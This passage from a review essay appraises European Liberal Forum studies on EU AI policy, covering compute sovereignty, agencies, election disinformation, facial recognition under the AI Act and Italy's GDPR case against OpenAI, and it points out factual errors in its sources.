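For example, a start-up making hospital software could use public computing credits to train an audited open model on data from a health trust, then test the result before selling it.

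Nestoras would concentrate on four sectors: health, sustainable industry and transport, multilingual public services and culture, and energy and infrastructure. Prem had also picked health, engineering and culture. Nestoras reports that Siemens has cut costs in European plants by up to 30% by predicting when machines will need maintenance, and that the Belgian grid operator Elia has cut errors in its solar and wind forecasts by up to 40%. He gives no source for either figure.

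Some of his success stories are also less European than they seem. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, came from DeepMind in London, which Google had bought in 2014, before AlphaFold existed. The French company Mistral, valued at about $10 billion in 2025, is a better example. But at the end of 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. The study's industry note describes a laboratory in Brittany that the French public institute Inria runs jointly with InterDigital, an American company. The laboratory's two main projects, on avatars and video compression, are far from frontier AI.

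A compute commons would help European start-ups train models, but it wouldn't stop foreign companies from buying the successful ones, and Nestoras says little about that.

### How far behind is Europe?

Nestoras writes that in 2024 Europe had less than 7% of global private investment in AI and less than 5% of the computing capacity for frontier models. His footnote cites a 2021 discussion paper, which can't contain figures for 2024, so readers can't check them from his citation.

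The computing figure is plausible. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of large AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves about 10% for everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. However, the dataset covers only part of the world's capacity.

The investment figure is harder to test. Nestoras puts global AI investment at nearly $200 billion in 2024. If the 7% refers to the same total, Europe received less than $14 billion. The 2020 recommendations describe the Commission's goal for the 2020s as an average of €20 billion a year. That goal includes public money, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests Europe fell well short.

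He also makes a technical mistake. He writes that the United States trains models on clusters "exceeding 10^25 floating-point operations" and that Europe's largest public facilities are ten times smaller. But 10^25 is a total number of operations, while a cluster's size is measured in operations per second. A cluster that performs 10^19 operations per second reaches 10^25 in about 12 days, and one that is ten times slower takes just under four months. Europe's smaller machines can therefore train a model that needs 10^25 operations, but each attempt takes longer and keeps other users off the machine.

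These errors don't mean that Europe is doing well, and the general diagnosis has wide support. The JRC argues that the EU needs industrial and technological capability as well as regulatory power to remain credible. Marconi, in *Reframing Open Strategic Autonomy in the EU Digital Ecosystem*, finds that EU policy is already moving from regulation alone towards building capacity at home and working with trusted partners.

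### New agencies and less bureaucracy

Nestoras wants an independent AI Ombudsman to handle complaints and an AI Safety Agency to test models and set safety baselines. These proposals are in tension with Hahn's call for less red tape. Nestoras says he doesn't want to multiply bureaucracies, but he doesn't name any existing body that the new ones would replace.

The proposals would overlap somewhat with existing arrangements. The AI Office can already evaluate general-purpose models, people can already complain to national authorities, and the Act's regulatory sandboxes resemble the test environments Nestoras proposes. An ombudsman could still help someone who has been refused a loan and doesn't know which authority to contact. A safety agency could reduce the burden on companies if every national authority accepted its tests, but if it only added another round of tests, companies would have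 the problem Hahn describes.

The editors, Cappelletti and colleagues, endorse the ombudsman, the agency and the data trusts in their conclusion. They also say that guardrails must not become barriers, and that "the challenge is not simplification alone, but predictability and proportionate enforcement." Their position is more moderate than Hahn's, and sensible, because a company can plan for a strict rule more easily than for an unclear one. But the editors set no budget for the new bodies and don't explain how these bodies would divide the work with the AI Office. They also ask for standardised conformity assessments, robustness tests and sustainability measures, which could all add paperwork.

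The editors' list of what sovereignty depends on includes data and talent but not computing power, which is probably the most expensive item on Nestoras's list. They do call for investment in AI infrastructure in their last paragraph, but they don't say how much or who should pay.

### The social democratic version

The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), affiliated with the Party of European Socialists, has published similar arguments. FEPS's *Strategic Autonomy Tech Alliances* (2022) argues that self-sufficiency in every important digital technology is neither feasible nor desirable, and recommends alliances instead. In *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, Bria (2026) argues, like Nestoras, that regulation alone is not enough. She supports the "EuroStack", a plan to build European capacity at every level from chips and cloud services to AI and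 shared data, and she too denies that this is protectionism.

Bria worries more than Nestoras about foreign suppliers cutting Europe off. She cites the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whose email account she says Microsoft blocked after American sanctions. Nestoras hopes that other countries will adopt European systems, while Bria wants to treat AI, data and computing as global public goods, develop them jointly with partners such as India, Brazil and the African Union, and give developing countries subsidised access to computing. Her approach would do more about the weak capacity that del Pozo describes, but it would cost European taxpayers more.

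Bria is more open than Nestoras about the bureaucracy she wants, asking for a coordination unit in the Commission, a task force at European Council level and a new board for digital sovereignty. She is also more specific about money, pointing to programmes such as Global Gateway, the EU's scheme for investment abroad, which aims to mobilise €300 billion between 2021 and 2027. Nestoras mentions existing EU programmes but no sums. The two are closer on public infrastructure than their foundations' party labels suggest. They differ more on private technology companies. Bria accuses these companies of extracting value from local economies, while Nestoras wants public infrastructure to support them.

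### Using AI that others have built

Europe can also benefit from AI without building it, a point Schulz makes in her introduction and Dejan Ravšelj and Aleksander Aristovnik develop in their chapter on productivity. About a third of EU workers had used an AI tool at work in the previous year, and about a fifth did so every week. The rate was 40% or more in countries such as Denmark and the Netherlands but below 20% in Bulgaria, Romania and Greece. Ravšelj and Aristovnik call this variation "fairly modest", although the highest rates are at least double the lowest. The gap between occupations is wider. More than a third of white-collar workers use AI, compared with only 6% of those in elementary jobs such as cleaning.

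The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise the EU's total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1% over five years. The OECD's estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year equals about 1.3% to 3% over the same period. Both forecasts date from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. A Danish company can gain from an American model as well as from a European one, so these figures support training and adoption more than they support a European compute commons. Dependence is still a worry, because a company that relies on a foreign model has more to lose if the supplier withdraws it.

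Sarah Howard and colleagues make a similar case for schools and universities. They report that learners felt less judged asking a chatbot than asking a person, which made them more willing to ask questions. They also warn that students may come to depend on AI and that the best versions cost money. They recommend training teachers and planning lessons around a clear purpose for the tool. ELF's 2026 paper *Society 6.0* belongs to the same line of work.

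Energy matters for both building and using AI, but Eloi Borgne's figures in the study are unreliable. He writes that electricity use by European data centres could rise by up to 28% by 2030, to 98.5 terawatt-hours (TWh), but his summary table gives 96 TWh for 2024 and a rise of 140%, to "150+ TWh". A 140% rise from 96 TWh would bring the total to 230 TWh, while a rise to 150 TWh would be only 56%. His point about timing is more useful for planning a compute commons. A data centre takes one to two years to build, but expanding the grid in advanced economies takes four to eight.

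## AI, elections and surveillance

ELF authors mostly want fewer or clearer rules when they write about industry, but several want more rules when they write about elections. Liberals have long distrusted officials who decide what people may say, and many now also distrust the platforms that decide what people see. Limiting a platform's power, however, usually means giving some power to a regulator. Privacy raises a similar problem, because the police can use the same camera to find a kidnapped child or to follow a protester.

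Gian Marco Bovenzi complains that the AI Act burdens companies but is much less cautious about rules on speech. In his policy brief for *From Algorithms to Ballots* (Zehndorfer, Kirjas and colleagues, 2025), he suggests "state agencies overseeing content shared on social media" and disclaimers on political posts, whether or not AI made them. He doesn't say what would stop a government from using such an agency against its critics.

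### Four countries, one volume

ELF published the volume in December 2025 with the Liberal Institute Skopje, the Boris Divković Foundation, Projekt: Polska, the Paddy Ashdown Forum and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. Three of its four countries are outside the EU.

| Country and author | Main evidence | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Elesa Zehndorfer | Bots supporting the Reform party, with about 150 million views before the 2024 election; fake news sites with Kremlin backing | Teaching people to spot fakes, mass flagging, AI detection, tougher platform law |
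| North Macedonia: Emil Kirjas | Bots in the 2020 election; low media literacy | A "digital democracy act", an oversight board, early adoption of EU digital law |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina: Aida Mahmutović and Enes Hodžić | Platforms' poor response to reports of harmful posts | Young "peer messengers", watchdogs, moderators who know the local languages |
| Poland: Aleksandra Więcka | Advertising and online formats in the 2025 presidential campaign | Emotional, participatory messages and a new liberal "myth" |

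Bovenzi introduces these cases with Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that collected data on up to 90 million Facebook users without their informed consent. He says the firm influenced the Brexit referendum, which he misdates to 2020 instead of 2016. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had played no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. Taking the data was a serious abuse whether or not it affected any votes.

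The best evidence against Zehndorfer's case is a finding she quotes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It found "no evidence" that AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes meaningfully affected British or European election results in 2024. Most of the people who saw such content already agreed with it. Zehndorfer replies that in a close election a campaign needs to move only a small, well-chosen group. A 2021 experiment by Tom Dobber and colleagues, which she cites, gives this some support. A faked video of a Dutch politician lowered people's opinion of him, but it damaged his party only among the voters it was aimed at, a smaller group than the researchers had expected. None of this shows that such targeting worked in a British election, and the figure of 150 million views doesn't measure how people voted.

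Social media has both helped and hurt liberals in North Macedonia. In 2015 and 2016, recordings that implicated senior officials in corruption spread on YouTube and Facebook and helped bring down an authoritarian government. Kirjas partly blames disinformation for the pro-European coalition's heavy defeat in 2024, but he also lists stalled EU talks, a weak economy and poor public services, which probably mattered more. He also describes a risk that has little to do with AI, which is that whoever governs can now use state advertising to reward friendly broadcasters. Before the 2024 election, a government led by the Social Democrats, allies of the country's Liberal Democrats, lifted a ban on such advertising in broadcast media.

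The Bosnian chapter has the most useful evidence on platforms. The fact-checking group Zašto ne ("Why not") reported 119 posts. Facebook answered none of its 71 reports and TikTok none of its 27. X acknowledged half of its 14 but never said what it had done about them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must acknowledge reports of illegal content and explain their decisions, so Kirjas's idea of adopting EU law early would help. But at least 76 of the reports concerned false political claims, and many false claims are legal. Mahmutović and Hodžić also write that deepfakes are becoming more common in Bosnia, but they don't describe a case.

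Więcka, who has advised Polish government bodies, argues that the right won the 2025 presidential election because it understood platforms better. Some of her own figures are evidence against this. The liberal candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, lost to Karol Nawrocki even though Trzaskowski's advertisements had more than 235 million views and Nawrocki's had just over 100 million. Joanna Senyszyn, another candidate, got millions of views on TikTok but only 1.09% of the vote. Więcka answers that targeting matters more than reach. Nawrocki's team ran 2,465 different advertisements before the first round, about four times Trzaskowski's total, and aimed them more precisely. She may be right, but she also describes voters who were tired of both main parties, and she can't separate the effect of that discontent from the effect of targeting.

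Her most striking case of unexplained political money is awkward for liberals because it involves Meta advertisements that supported Trzaskowski and attacked his rivals. Someone spent more than 490,000 złoty (over €100,000) on them, apparently with foreign funding. Trzaskowski's team suggested that conservatives or Russian services had posed as his supporters.

### Rules for platforms or better arguments?

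Zehndorfer's proposal for mass flagging is the least liberal remedy in the volume. Organised groups of liberals would report the same posts at the same time, so that a platform's software shows them to fewer people. A far-right group could do the same to liberal posts. The evidence is also weaker than she suggests, because the study she relies on, by Liang, Zhu and Li, measured the effect of Twitter's own labelling of state-controlled media, not of coordinated reporting by users.

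Transparency rules for political advertising fit liberal principles better, because they show voters who is paying without restricting what anyone may say. Bovenzi and Kirjas both support them. The EU has had such a law in full effect since October 2025, but Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU, so small parties lost a cheap way to reach voters.

Speakers at a European Liberal Forum (ELF) event disagreed about how much to regulate. The opening panel's title mentioned robots, disinformation, mass surveillance and post-truth, but according to ELF's summary the speakers mostly discussed platforms. Anouk van Brug, a Renew Europe MEP, described the hate speech she saw while campaigning and asked for regulation combined with a culture of respect. Katja Muñoz of the German Council on Foreign Relations explained how algorithms manipulate users and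 amplify their biases. Krisztina Stump of the European Commission wanted a strong common framework that holds technology companies to account. Quang-Minh Lepescheux of Microsoft, one of ELF's donors, instead stressed cooperation between companies and regulators. On a later panel, Brigitte van den Berg, an MEP and ELF board member, warned that careless regulation could stifle AI's "democratising potential".

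In *Repackaging the Concept of Liberty*, Kész (2025), a former Hungarian MP, puts more of the blame on liberals. He argues that they look down on voters, talk mainly to each other and have let the far right take over the language of personal freedom. His six proposals include seeking out debates with opponents, taking the initiative on social media and showing how freedom improves daily life. He takes Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation seriously, but says the enemy is the troll farm, not far-right voters.

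Much of this is sensible, though his main example of freedom is strange. He describes how the far-right Alternative for Germany won votes by telling Germans that they should decide whom they live with. Later he presents a nearly identical idea as a liberal principle, but a liberal would normally ask about the freedom of the people being kept out.

Kész also mentions Romania, where Călin Georgescu won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 after campaigning on TikTok. Kész writes that the courts postponed the election, but the Constitutional Court annulled it, throwing out millions of votes already cast in order to protect the election. This is a stark example of the liberal dilemma, but Kész gives it only a sentence.

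### Can AI change voters' minds?

Much of the evidence in Zehndorfer and colleagues suggests that online material hardens opinions more than it changes them. Więcka quotes Magdalena Kamińska, who researches Polish memes and thinks they mainly strengthen the boundaries of political bubbles. That fits what the Turing Institute found about AI-enabled disinformation in 2024.

Even a damaging news story may change few votes. During the Polish campaign, journalists reported that Nawrocki had taken over an elderly man's flat for a fraction of its value and had not cared for him as agreed. In a May 2025 poll, 49.7% of respondents didn't believe Nawrocki's explanation, but his support fell by only 1.5%. His team believed that some embarrassed supporters were hiding their views from pollsters, so the real drop may have been smaller.

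None of these examples involves a chatbot that argues with one voter at a time. Unlike a meme, a chatbot can answer a voter's own objections, so the Turing Institute's reassuring finding may be a poor guide to an election in which campaigns use chatbots.

The case for making campaigns disclose their chatbots doesn't depend on how persuasive the chatbots are. Disclosure lets voters and journalists see who is behind a chatbot, though it won't make people immune to its influence. The AI Act already classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the duties don't begin until December 2027. The evidence on bubbles also supports Kész's advice to seek out opponents, because liberals who post only for their own supporters will win few new votes.

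Zehndorfer cites a 2023 study by Kaiser and Mayer, which found that showing public posts containing misinformation to fewer people cut engagement with it by more than half in some cases, while fact-checking had no statistically significant effect. This supports asking platforms to change what their software promotes, although lower engagement doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Neither this remedy nor mass flagging would work on a chatbot, because a private conversation contains no public post to hide or report. Teaching people to recognise deepfakes may still be worthwhile, but it addresses a different problem. Bovenzi's state agencies would also struggle, because a regulator can test a chatbot before a campaign uses it, but checking what it tells each voter would mean reading private conversations.

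### Facial recognition and the police

Šárka Shoup discusses surveillance by the state in "We Do Not Want Big Brother in the EU", a chapter in the volume edited by Aristovnik and colleagues. She lists real-time biometric identification in public places among the uses that the AI Act bans, and expects the Act to eliminate "any mass surveillance". That is too optimistic. Article 5 lets the police use live facial recognition when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

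- finding missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must first pass its own law to allow this. A court or independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data. Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data to work out a person's political opinions, with a narrow exception for some police work.

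Shoup shows how the exceptions divided Czech MEPs. Marcel Kolaja of the Pirate Party said the law had "explicitly legalised" an Orwellian tool. Michaela Šojdrová, a Christian Democrat, welcomed the chance to search for some of the 250,000 children who go missing in the EU each year. (Shoup's statement that "the people" welcome the Act looks like a mistranslation of the Christian Democrats' Czech nickname, not a poll result.)

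Kolaja overstates his case, because the Act doesn't authorise any police force to use the technology. But he has good reason to worry. Article 5 doesn't ban the police from running recorded footage through facial recognition. The Act treats that as high-risk and requires authorisation, but these duties don't apply yet. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security, and a government that wanted to watch its opponents might well use that exemption as an excuse.

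### Italy's dispute with OpenAI

Companies hold power over personal data too. Michele Farisco's chapter in the same volume describes how Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped ChatGPT in 2023. The authority complained that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, didn't tell people enough about the data it collected, lacked an adequate legal basis for training on personal data, risked spreading false information about real people and had no working age check. OpenAI restored the service after it published more information, let people in Europe object to the use of their data and asked new users for their date of birth. Children can get past this check by entering a false date. In early 2024 the authority formally accused OpenAI of breaking privacy law.

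Farisco thinks privacy is only part of the problem. He worries that people will credit a chatbot with competence and judgement and let it make choices for them, including moral ones. He argues that the risk is greater because people readily see human qualities in software designed to answer like a human. His remedies are vaguer, and include public consultation, careful language from developers and "agile and open-ended regulation".

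The case was still open when Farisco wrote. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), included training without a legal basis. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts, and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

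The court ruled that Italy lost jurisdiction once OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, Rijo reports in *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main European base. The court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, but *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, calls the ruling a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

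Fabio Telarico worries about authorities that are too weak to act, but Italy's authority acted quickly and still lost. The one-stop shop spares companies from dealing with a separate regulator in every country, a simplicity liberals usually want. It also means an Italian's privacy can depend on how much effort the Irish authority is willing to make.

### Data in parliaments

*Smart Parliaments*, a book edited by Fotios Fitsilis and George Mikros, is the closest ELF comes to making a case for AI as an aid to democracy. ELF's *It is time to reboot the EU's operating system!* doesn't mention AI in its description of the book, which it presents as a practical guide to using data in legislative work and in parliamentary diplomacy, meaning contacts between parliaments.

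The idea extends easily to AI. An MP's office could use a language model to group thousands of similar amendments, or to compare a bill with existing law. Opposition MPs would probably gain most, since ministers already have departments to do this. This use of AI doesn't require restricting speech or watching citizens. The main danger is error. If a summary leaves out an important amendment, MPs may vote without knowing it exists, so staff would still need to check the summary against the original texts.
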